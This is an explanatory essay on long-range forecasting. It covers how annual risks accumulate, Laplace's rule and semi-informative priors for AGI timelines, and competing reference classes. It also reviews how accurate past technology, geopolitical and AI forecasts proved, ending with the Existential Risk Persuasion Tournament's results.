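### Converting a yearly rate to a longer period

If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is

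P = 1 − (1 − f)^T.

The term 1 − f is the chance of getting through one year without the event, and raising it to the power T gives the chance of getting through T years without it. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues use nuclear war as an example in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, a study of geopolitical forecasts up to 25 years ahead. A constant 1% chance of nuclear war each year gives a 63.4% chance of at least one over a century. People who add the yearly chances get 100%, and people who average them get 1%.

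Adding the yearly chances is nearly right over short periods. At 1% a year, the chance over a decade is 9.6%, close to the 10% that adding gives. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people underestimate how fast risk accumulates, and this is the larger danger. The formula can expose this mistake, because someone who gives a catastrophe a 10% chance in every decade must also give it a 65% chance over a century.

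They can avoid that conclusion if they expect the risk to change. If the yearly chance starts at 1% but shrinks by a twentieth each year, the total chance over a century is only about 18%. A person who thinks a new technology is dangerous mainly while people learn to control it could reasonably expect a decline like this.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk also lowers the cumulative risk. Suppose the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The average is 1%, but the chance of the event within a century is 43%, compared with 63.4% if the yearly risk were known to be 1%. Each year without the event makes the zero-risk possibility more likely, so the forecaster's estimate for the following year should fall. Forecasters therefore need a rule for how much to lower their estimate when an event has never happened.

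### Laplace's rule and semi-informative priors

The simplest estimate of the chance of success is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. If every attempt has failed, this gives zero, but three failures are far too few to justify that estimate. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed first assuming that the unknown chance is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0% and 100%. After n failures and no successes, his rule gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success, as if the forecaster had seen one extra success and one extra failure.

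The chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is then m/(n + m + 1). Researchers usually date the field of AI to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as one failed attempt to build AGI, there have been 70 failures, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/81, or 12.3%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, points out that the same rule would have been absurdly optimistic in 1956, giving AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. Counting one attempt a month instead of one a year raises the chance in the first ten years to 99%. This change hardly affects the forecast made after 70 years, which becomes 12.5%, but the excessive optimism at the start still inflates that later forecast.

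Davidson's remedy is to replace the 50% with a more sensible probability for the first year. The result is a "semi-informative prior", a starting probability that uses some general knowledge about technology but no detailed evidence about AI. If the first-year chance is 1/N, and the forecaster gives that starting belief the weight Davidson usually prefers, the formula becomes

P = m/(N + n + m − 1).

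Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. A first-year chance of 1/100 gives a chance of 10/179, or 5.6%, over the next ten years, and a first-year chance of 1/300 gives 10/379, or 2.6%.

A first-year chance of 1/N implies even odds of success within the first N − 1 years. Someone who chooses 1/300 would therefore have given AGI, in 1956, even odds of arriving within about three centuries. Seventy years of failure lowers that person's yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/370, whereas under Laplace's rule the chance falls from 1/2 to 1/72. A very low forecast for the coming decade therefore has to rest mainly on a belief that AGI was always going to be extremely hard, and only slightly on the lack of success so far.

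Davidson used four reference classes to choose the first-year chance:

- Scientific fields have achieved many ambitious goals. Davidson lists 11, with a median time of 75 years, but a list of successes omits the failures, so the cautious reading is 1/300.
- Notable mathematical conjectures were solved at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year, in data from before AI systems took up such problems.
- Inventions that transform work and society are rare enough to suggest a limit of about 1/130.
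- Researchers were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020. If each had a first-year chance above 1/100, the method would predict an implausible stream of revolutions.

From these four arguments, Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 and a central value of about 1/300. He calls all four fairly weak and thinks others' estimates could reasonably differ from his by a factor of three or more.

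A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, objected that a "first trial" at AGI is not clearly defined and has no sensible probability. Davidson answers this kind of criticism by saying that nobody has to believe in literal trials. The formula amounts to a probability distribution over the total effort AGI will need, and people can judge directly whether that distribution looks reasonable. This answers the objection about trials, but it means the forecast depends mostly on the forecaster's judgment.

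### Counting effort instead of years

Calendar years are a crude measure of attempts, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson therefore also tried counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI as one attempt. A field that grows faster then makes more attempts each year. AI publications had grown by about 11% a year, while US research effort as a whole had grown by 4.3%. On those figures, a year of AI research counts as about two and a half ordinary years. If that growth rate applied throughout the 70 years and continues, the chances for the next decade change as follows:

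| First-year chance | Counting calendar years | Counting research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 8.3% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 5.0% |

Under Laplace's rule the change makes almost no difference, because faster growth adds past failures in the same proportion as future attempts. But the change nearly doubles the chance for someone who started at 1/300. That person expected AGI to take about 300 years of research at the normal pace, and the field is moving more than twice that fast.

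Using computing power to measure progress can change the answer more. On Davidson's figures, the computing power used for the largest AI system grew by nearly 18 powers of ten between 1956 and 2020, starting from what one dollar would buy in 1956. If the largest system of 2036 cost $100 billion to train, it would add another 6.3 powers of ten, or 36% of the growth up to 2020, even though those 16 years are only 25% as long as the 64 before them. If it cost $100 million, the added growth would be 19%, so the result depends heavily on a guess about spending.

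Davidson used data up to 2020 to estimate the chance of AGI by 2036. His central estimates were 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting research effort and 15% counting computing power. The last figure is higher partly because he gave weight to starting the count much later, when computers became powerful enough to make AGI plausible. Combining the methods gave 8%, and other reasonable choices gave between 1% and 18%.

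An early starting date can also produce a very low estimate. Counting attempts to automate work from 5000 BC adds thousands of failures and lowers the chance by 2036 to about 0.2%, whatever the first-year chance. This treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the ancient period amounted to only a few hundred attempts, and the estimates returned to between 1% and 7%.

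### Different classes give different answers

Any event belongs to many reference classes, and no formula determines which one to use. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference class problem. Mellers and colleagues report that the Good Judgment Project trained its forecasters to consider several classes before turning to the details of a case. For transformative AI, different classes produce very different estimates.

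Skeptics often choose failed predictions of doom as the reference class. One such prediction, which expired in November 2026, came from a 1960 paper in *Science* by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted a curve to past population growth, and the curve reached infinity on that date. If a critic collects 100 failed predictions like this, Laplace's rule gives the next one about a 1% chance of coming true. If the critic then finds 900 more in old pamphlets, the chance falls to 0.1%, although the world is no safer. The count measures the reliability of people who predict doom, so it is a reason to distrust a prediction that rests only on someone's authority. It has little bearing on a danger for which there is separate evidence.

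Abrupt jumps in technology are another candidate reference class. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) searched 38 technological trends for sudden jumps worth at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events produced clear jumps of that size in at least one trend. Nuclear weapons, for example, delivered about 7,000 years' worth of progress in explosive energy per unit of weight. The average rate was about one large, clear jump per trend per thousand years. The researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they regard their results as a loose upper bound.

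The same data can seem much less reassuring, since 32% of the trends had at least one large, clear jump in their history. *A prior for technological discontinuities* estimates how often such jumps occur. In a discussion of it, one of the AI Impacts investigators argued that 32% might be too low, because an overlapping list of technologies gave 42%, but also that the true rate might be much lower, because some categories, such as robotics, are so broad that they contain many separate chances for a jump.

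Past accelerations of economic growth suggest the most dramatic change. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, modeled two million years of world output as three periods of steady growth. Output doubled every 224,000 years among hunters and every 909 years among farmers, and would double about every six years once the industrial period was fully established. Hanson wrote that if the next change resembles the earlier two, it could come within a century, and output could then double about every two weeks.

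Hanson reached that date by counting how many times the economy doubled in each period. If he had counted calendar years instead, two accelerations in two million years would make the chance of another this century only about 0.01%. Even his own method gives scattered dates for the next acceleration, 1976 or 1996 with one measure of growth and 2067 or 2075 with another.

| Reference class | Base rate | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 100 years |
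|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of world growth, by calendar years | 2 in 2 million years | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Large, clear jump in one technological trend | 1 in 1,000 a year | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| Solution of one notable mathematical conjecture | 1 in 170 a year | 5.7% | 45% |
| Any transformative invention (upper limit) | 1 in 130 a year | 7.4% | 54% |

The table assumes constant rates. Its estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. The jump rate concerns how suddenly a technology improves, but AGI could arrive through steady progress. The growth figures concern effects on the economy, which might follow AGI by decades. The rest of the disagreement is real, and a forecaster who reports only one of these numbers hides the most important choice in the forecast, which is the choice of base rate.

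Experts who study the same history disagree about whether it shows a pattern. Much of the argument about growth uses the equation g = s × y^B, where g is the growth rate, y is the size of the economy or population, and s and B are constants. Growth is steady if B is zero, while doubling the economy doubles its growth rate if B is one, as in von Foerster's curve. Ben Garfinkel tested that second pattern and rejected it in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*. David Roodman replied that any value of B above zero means accelerating growth, and estimated B at about 0.55 since 10,000 BC.

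### Counting extinctions when only survivors can count

Reference classes for human extinction are also difficult to use because anyone alive to count past cases will always find none. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people who rely on the historical record will therefore systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that destroy their observers.

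A simple model from Ćirković's earlier paper, *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), shows the effect. If 100 planets like Earth each had a 50% chance of a certain catastrophe and a 10% chance of surviving it, about 50 would escape the catastrophe and five of the other 50 would survive it. Historians on the 55 inhabited planets would find the catastrophe in only five of their records, or 9%, although its true chance was 50%. The error grows as the chance of survival falls.

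Thomas, in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, denies that the historical record is biased in this way. One reason to doubt the bias is that survival is itself evidence. The chance of being alive with a clean record is 50% in the dangerous world above and 95% in a safer world where the catastrophe has a 5% chance, so a clean record favors the safer world by almost two to one. An outside observer would draw the same conclusion. The record becomes nearly worthless only if people take their survival for granted, since 91% of survivors in the dangerous world have a clean record, compared with 99.5% in the safer one.

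Taking survival for granted can seem strange. In a well-known example, a prisoner survives a firing squad of expert marksmen. He could not have observed any other result, but he still has good reason to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Philosophers disagree about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence in this way.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) avoid the dispute for natural disasters in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* If cosmic accidents often destroyed planets, most observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed relatively late, which implies with 99.9% confidence that such accidents sterilize a planet at most once in a billion years. This limit covers only events that the inhabitants do not cause. The record for dangers from new technology is only decades long, so it would provide little reassurance even if Thomas is right. The objection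 does not apply to counts of inventions, jumps or growth accelerations, because these leave people alive to record them.

### When a trend or a causal model should override the base rate

Kahneman explains how to adjust a base rate with the example of guessing a woman's height. Someone who knows only what city she lives in should guess the average height of women there. If they then learn that her son plays center for his school basketball team, they should guess higher. To work out how much to adjust a forecast, Bayes' rule multiplies the base-rate odds of the event by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't.

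| Base rate for the next ten years | After evidence 10 times likelier if the event is coming | After evidence 1,000 times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| 12.3% | 58% | 99% |
| 5.6% | 37% | 98% |
| 2.6% | 21% | 96% |

The choice of base rate still matters a great deal when the evidence is moderate. Only when the evidence is very strong does that choice hardly matter, and only then does a model override the base rate. Forecasters can easily overstate the strength of their evidence by counting it more than once, for example by treating five records set by the same AI system as five independent signs that AGI is near.

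A causal model deserves more weight than the base rate when people understand the mechanism and can measure what drives it. Nothing in the history of explosives before 1945 suggested that a bomb could be thousands of times more powerful for its weight, but physicists who knew how much energy a splitting uranium nucleus releases had good reason to ignore that history. Flyvbjerg applies a similar standard to ordinary projects. Managers may correct their cost estimates by less than the base rate implies only if they have evidence that they estimate costs better than their predecessors did.

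Claims about AGI rarely meet the physicists' standard, but the evidence can still justify a large adjustment. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* starts from the low base rate of jumps in technological progress, then considers reasons to expect a jump with AGI. One reason is that humans became vastly more successful than other apes after a short period of evolution, so a small improvement in intelligence might have enormous effects. This is a single case, and engineers do not work the way evolution does, so it supports at most a modest increase in the probability of a jump.

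Refusing to adjust a base rate is also a mistake. Davidson's method deliberately leaves out how capable AI systems are and how fast they are improving. In 2021 he thought this made its near-term estimates too high, because AI systems then fell far short of AGI. The same omission makes the estimates too low when systems improve quickly, and some forecasters who relied on base rates underestimated how fast AI would progress.

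Trends need the same scrutiny as base rates. Von Foerster's curve fitted centuries of population data but failed because birth rates fell as people grew richer. Unlike a fitted curve, a causal model can explain both the acceleration and the slowdown. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* attributes past acceleration to a loop in which more people had more ideas, which raised output and so supported more people. The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI might restore it if higher output could pay for more machines that produce ideas. However, economists built the model after seeing both the acceleration and the slowdown, so its agreement with them is a weak test.

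A better test is to fit the model to part of the record and compare its predictions with the rest. Hanson did this with two versions of his growth model, using only data up to 1900. One version predicted that the world economy would grow 35-fold during the 20th century, close to the actual 37-fold. The version Hanson preferred, which fitted the full history slightly better, predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the full transition to industrial growth around 2060 instead of 2020.

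## How well past long-range technology forecasts did

Hanson could test his growth model on the 20th century because economists had estimated output for those years. Checking old forecasts of inventions takes more work, because researchers have to find the predictions, decide what they meant and establish what happened. A few have done this for large collections of long-range forecasts and found success rates ranging from 14% to about 76%. Much of that spread comes from different definitions of success.

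### How researchers counted successes

In the 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. A panel of eight experts later graded the list (Albright, 2002, *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*). The grades ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for an absurd one (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*). About 45% of the forecasts passed, which required an average grade of 2 or better. The panel gave its best grades to forecasts such as cheap worldwide communication and "pervasive business use of computers", and its worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

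Futurists have tended to report better results for themselves. Hines (2009) admits in *How accurate are your forecasts* that futurists often lack a credible answer when asked how accurate they are. He put his own team's accuracy at about 67%, but when he graded Kahn and Wiener's list, he found that only 49% of the innovations had clearly arrived by 2000, with another 25% close. His team may have been better at forecasting, but people who grade their own predictions also have reasons to be lenient.

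*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) studied 300 technology forecasts and counted one as successful only if the event happened close to the predicted date. The allowed error was 30% of the forecast's horizon, so an event predicted ten years ahead could come up to three years early or late. By this rule, 38–39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

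Open Philanthropy then commissioned one of the same researchers to apply the rule to long-range forecasts on more subjects. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) examined 769 forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. Mullins could establish the outcomes of 435, of which 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate was 37% for technology forecasts, 41% for population and 18% for the economy.

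The highest figure comes from forecasts of military technology. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions about 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the predictions from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. A prediction counted as entirely true if the system was in use or on sale anywhere in the world, or if a prototype had passed its tests.

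| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | Up to 33 years | Average grade from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300, including shorter ones | Over 10 years | Date within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | 435 | 10 years or more | Date within 30% of the horizon | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 years | Average rating from army scientists | 0.76 |

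The results are hard to compare because the tests differ so much. Suppose someone predicted in 1996 that armies would have a certain robot by 2020, and the robot went on sale in 2005. Kott and Perconti's assessors would rate that prediction entirely true. It would fail under the 30% rule, because the robot would have had to arrive between 2013 and 2027.

Even within a single study, the success rate can vary considerably depending on how success is defined. In Kott and Perconti's study, it rose to 81% when they counted every prediction that was at least half true, and to 89% when they counted those that had pointed to a promising direction for research. The latter standard may suit a research manager deciding where to invest, but it doesn't measure whether a predicted machine would exist on time.

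The stricter rule also has faults. Open Philanthropy found that Mullins had treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, which led to some strange verdicts. A 1975 forecast of the antennas that three deep-space communication stations would have in 1985 counted as a failure, with an error of 13 years, because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Another forecast was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would have jobs in 1990. The actual figure was 58.5%, but the forecast counted as a failure because the share had already reached 55% in 1985.

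### Which forecasts did better

Forecasts about computing and communications were the most accurate in several of these studies. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts in that field were correct, compared with 50% or less in each of the other eight fields. Kott and Perconti found an average rating of 0.87 for technologies that gather, process or disrupt information and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. If the two groups were equally predictable, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they could not explain why from their data.

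Albright suggests that forecasters did well on computers and communication systems because the components had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years by 1967. Forecasters could extend that trend and ask what people would do with the results. No such trend existed for human hibernation. The explanation is plausible, but Albright proposed it after seeing the results, and Kott and Perconti consider the reasons for their own gap "far from obvious". If Albright is right, forecasters who did well on computers might do no better than others once the trend ended.

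In Mullins's data, forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, and those that relied on expert opinion only 16%. This is limited evidence that trend forecasts are more accurate, because each group drew on few sources. The expert forecasts came almost entirely from a 1964 study by the research organization RAND, so their low success rate may reflect that study more than expert forecasting in general. The trend forecasts came from three documents with very different success rates: 68% for NASA's space forecasts, 43% for a United Nations report on city populations, and 20% for another on agriculture.

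Fye and colleagues had found a similar advantage for numerical methods in predicting dates, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. A planner who needs to know whether a technology is possible might therefore prefer expert forecasts, even though they score badly when the date must be right.

Fye and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply beyond a ten-year horizon, but Mullins found no decline, with success rates of 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond 20. The 30% rule allows a 30-year forecast to miss by nine years but a ten-year forecast by only three, so the success rate can stay constant even if errors grow in proportion to the horizon. However, Fye and colleagues used the same rule, so it can't explain why their results differ from Mullins's.

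### Why success rates do not measure calibration

Very few of these forecasters stated probabilities, which are needed to test calibration. Kahn and Wiener came closest, writing that one could find a responsible opinion that each innovation had "a great likelihood" of arriving by 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates.

Muehlhauser takes this to mean that Kahn and Wiener expected 90 to 95 of the 100 innovations to arrive. As support, he cites a separate list of 25 "less likely" developments, which they described as even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That allows probabilities of up to 83%, so they were presumably more confident in the main list. If so, they were very overconfident, since only about 45% of those forecasts were correct. Giving each innovation a 92.5% chance would have produced an average Brier score of 0.47, compared with 0.25 for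 answering 50% every time.

Kahn and Wiener also wrote that their book was not an attempt to "predict" any particular part of the future. Muehlhauser considers a milder reading, in which "a great likelihood" could mean as little as 65%. If Kahn and Wiener gave 90 of the 100 innovations that chance and ruled out the other ten, they would still have expected 58 or 59 to arrive. They look overconfident on this reading too, but much less so.

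Kott and Perconti removed the few expressions of uncertainty in their sources. If an author wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in some line of research, they changed this to say that it would be available by then. This made the predictions easier to grade, but it also meant that a cautious author and a reckless one would get the same score for the same technology. The average score of 0.76 therefore can't show whether any of the authors were well calibrated.

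Vague wording is a separate problem. Open Philanthropy gives further examples of forecasts that are easy or hard to check:

| Year | Forecast | Can someone check it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 | World population will grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000 | Yes |
| 1977 | US cars will average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 | Yes |
| 1980 | In 2000, 400 cities will have more than a million people | Only roughly, because the available sources lacked figures for 2000 and definitions of a city vary |
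| 1964 | A central data store with "wide access" will operate between 1971 and 1991 | No, because "wide" could mean thousands of users or billions |
| 1964 | "General immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases will be available in 2000 | No, because it could mean one universal vaccine or many ordinary ones |

Mullins had trouble with vague wording and missing data. The 1964 RAND study predicted that by 1984 soldiers would carry a lightweight rocket weapon, but the bazooka had existed since 1942, so the authors presumably meant something else. Mullins also left out about 43% of the forecasts that had seemed clear enough to assess, for lack of time or reliable information. If those forecasts did better or worse than the rest, the published success rate is misleading.

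A success rate also means little without some idea of how hard the forecasts were. In 1967, the spread of computers through business may have seemed either obvious to any engineer or bold. Muehlhauser points out that there is no way to tell, because nobody polled experts at the time on the same 100 innovations. Kott and Perconti's list includes forecasts that contradict each other. One source expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft by 2020, and another expected no such guns on the ground or in the air.

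Mullins estimated that a random guess at a date would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every forecasting method beat this baseline. But Mullins tested only whether any method did significantly worse than guessing, which does not show that every method did better. In the sample used for the test, expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, below the baseline. Open Philanthropy is also unconvinced by the 21% figure, partly because many of the forecasts were not about dates.

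The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate. This is reasonable when planners want a range of futures to prepare for. But someone deciding how much to spend on a danger with a claimed probability of 10% needs that number to be about right.

### Forecasts that stated probabilities

The geopolitical study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues does include stated probabilities at long horizons. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, and back the claim with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders, including secessions. Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers after the last forecast period ended in 2022. The 1988 group had 13 people, including four specialists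 in nuclear proliferation. The 1997 group had 34, including 11 proliferation specialists and nine specialists in border conflicts.

The table gives their average Brier scores, with a baseline for someone who always gave the share of cases that did change as the probability of change. Nobody could have known those shares in advance, so the baseline is hard to beat.

| Subject | Horizon | Share that changed | Baseline | Specialists | Others |
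|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Specialists did better than others on nuclear weapons but not on borders. On both subjects, scores were worse for longer forecasts, partly because more countries change over 25 years than over five, which makes outcomes harder to predict. Comparing the scores with the baseline adjusts for this. On nuclear weapons, specialists only matched the baseline at five years but had half its error at 25. On borders, both groups had about a third less error than the baseline at five and ten years, but only about an eighth less at 25.

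The specialists' advantage was mostly in discrimination. For the 25-year horizon, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that did not, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. Both groups were well calibrated, with stated probabilities typically differing from actual frequencies by around five percentage points. Good calibration was easier because most countries never changed and 65% of all answers were zero. The answer scale had no option between 0% and 10%.

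Tetlock and colleagues also tested whether specialists were simply quicker to warn. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. For warnings about borders, the figures were 24% and 27%. Among cases in which a country did not go nuclear, false alarms were about equally rare in both groups, at 1.9% for specialists and 2.2% for generalists. Among cases in which a country did go nuclear, leaving out answers of exactly 50%, specialists gave a warning in 74% and generalists in 41%. The specialists' warnings were more reliable mainly because they recognized more of the real dangers.

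These results rest on very few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, and the same three countries are counted again for each forecaster and time horizon. The forecasters had only about a minute for each country, and Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a "sporting chance". They say the results show that skill over 25 years is possible, but don't estimate how common it is.

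The study applies only partly to technology. By 1997 the physics of nuclear weapons was half a century old, and forecasters had to judge which governments would use it to build them. Specialists could follow known weapons programs and judge what might stop them. Forecasting which countries will adopt an existing technology is a similar task. Forecasting a machine that nobody has built is harder, because there is no list of candidates and often no agreement about what building it would require. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that specialists had no advantage in forecasting border changes because political scientists understand the causes of those changes less well than engineers understand the requirements for a bomb. If so, expertise may help least in forecasting poorly understood technologies.

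In 1997, proliferation specialists in the study gave an average chance of 11% that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, while the others gave 18%. No one did, so the specialists scored better, but Tetlock and colleagues calculate that a nuclear war would have reversed the ranking.

More recent work has tested probabilities for technology itself, but over short periods. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) compares statistical models that estimated the probability that each of many capabilities would advance in each year from 2005 to 2023, making 2,393 predictions per model. One model used only four measures of past advances. Adding 20 measures of products on the market made the ranking of likely advances worse in most years, and the larger model's higher probabilities were too high. Extra information can evidently make forecasts more confident without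 making them more accurate. It is unknown whether the same would happen over 20 years.

### Whether forecasts err early or late

Fye and colleagues found that, overall, forecasts overestimated the time an event would take as often as they underestimated it. According to a saying often credited to the futurist Roy Amara, people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Applied to dates, this would mean that events predicted for the next few years tend to arrive late, and events predicted for decades ahead tend to arrive early.

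Mullins found the same balance for forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins also plotted the errors against the forecast horizon and did not see the pattern the saying implies, in which the most distant forecasts are the most likely to come true early. Twelve extreme cases produced a slight trend in the opposite direction.

The balance is less solid than it appears, because a timing error can be calculated only for an event that has happened. In Mullins's main sample of 423 forecasts, 236 had a timing error. The calculation left out the other 187, many of which had predicted something that still hadn't happened. Among the forecasts based on expert opinion, the 19 that came true did so about six years earlier than predicted on average, which makes the experts look too cautious. But another 39 had not come true, and counting their predicted dates as too early would make the experts look too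 optimistic about the pace of change.

Kahn and Wiener's list also leans toward optimism, since more than half of their "very likely" innovations failed to arrive in 33 years. But a list of predicted inventions reveals optimism more readily than pessimism, because it omits whatever the forecasters failed to imagine. Kott and Perconti call these missing technologies a profound limitation of their study and of the field. The second half of the saying remains largely untested until someone counts them.

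Tetlock and colleagues expected specialists to exaggerate the risks that make their own field important, which could be another reason for forecasts of danger to lean toward alarm. Over 25 years, proliferation specialists overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons by an average of four percentage points, but generalists overestimated it by six. Specialists in border conflicts underestimated the risk of border changes by four points.

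## How well forecasts about artificial intelligence have done

The best-known early forecasts about AI were much too optimistic. In 1958 the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected researchers to largely solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation.

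In 2012 the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third named a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts named similar dates, and the predictions that had already failed were similar to those still open. These findings are a good reason to give little weight to any one expert's date, but they are weak evidence that human-level AI is far away. People who always say "in about 20 years" would have built up the same record by 2012 whether it was due in 2030 or 2130.

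Later researchers asked for probabilities instead of a single date. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answer was a 50% chance by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Those dates are still ahead, so most evidence on the accuracy of AI forecasts comes from questions with much shorter horizons.

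### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The organizers hoped the two groups would learn from each other and agree on better estimates.

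The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in groups of only superforecasters or only experts, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes, before the organizers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts for a second debate. In the last stage, participants read the arguments of another merged group and gave their final forecasts. Because no one could be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction, the organizers paid for persuasive arguments, for accuracy on nearer events and for predicting what other participants would say.

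The table gives median forecasts for 2100. In these forecasts, "catastrophe" meant an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant a fall in population to below 5,000. The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the nuclear figures from the online discussion beneath it, and the AI figures from Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

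| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The institute found that the gap between the groups, in percentage points, was widest on AI. As a ratio, the gap on extinction was about the same for AI as for nuclear war, with experts' estimates seven or eight times higher on both. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to do so for nuclear weapons and biological threats, so part of the disagreement may come from how dangerous people think the world is in general rather than from what they know about AI.

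The groups agreed much more closely when they had past cases to count. Astral Codex Ten points out that both made similar forecasts of global warming and of how often the World Health Organization would declare emergencies. They disagreed about events with no precedent, where forecasters must choose among very different base rates.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite the payments for good arguments. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, thought 59 questions spread the debate too thinly. Many of his fellow superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and he could not get them to look closely at why he disagreed.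 Another participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback from others.

The experts' median may also not represent expert opinion. McCluskey noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about existential risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters.

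The answer format may also have affected the forecasts. In a separate survey of the public, people who stated the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or had thought about the subject before. But even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the experts and the superforecasters.

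### How the tournament's first questions turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 dated questions had resolved. The results for AI, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, show the probability that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
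| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
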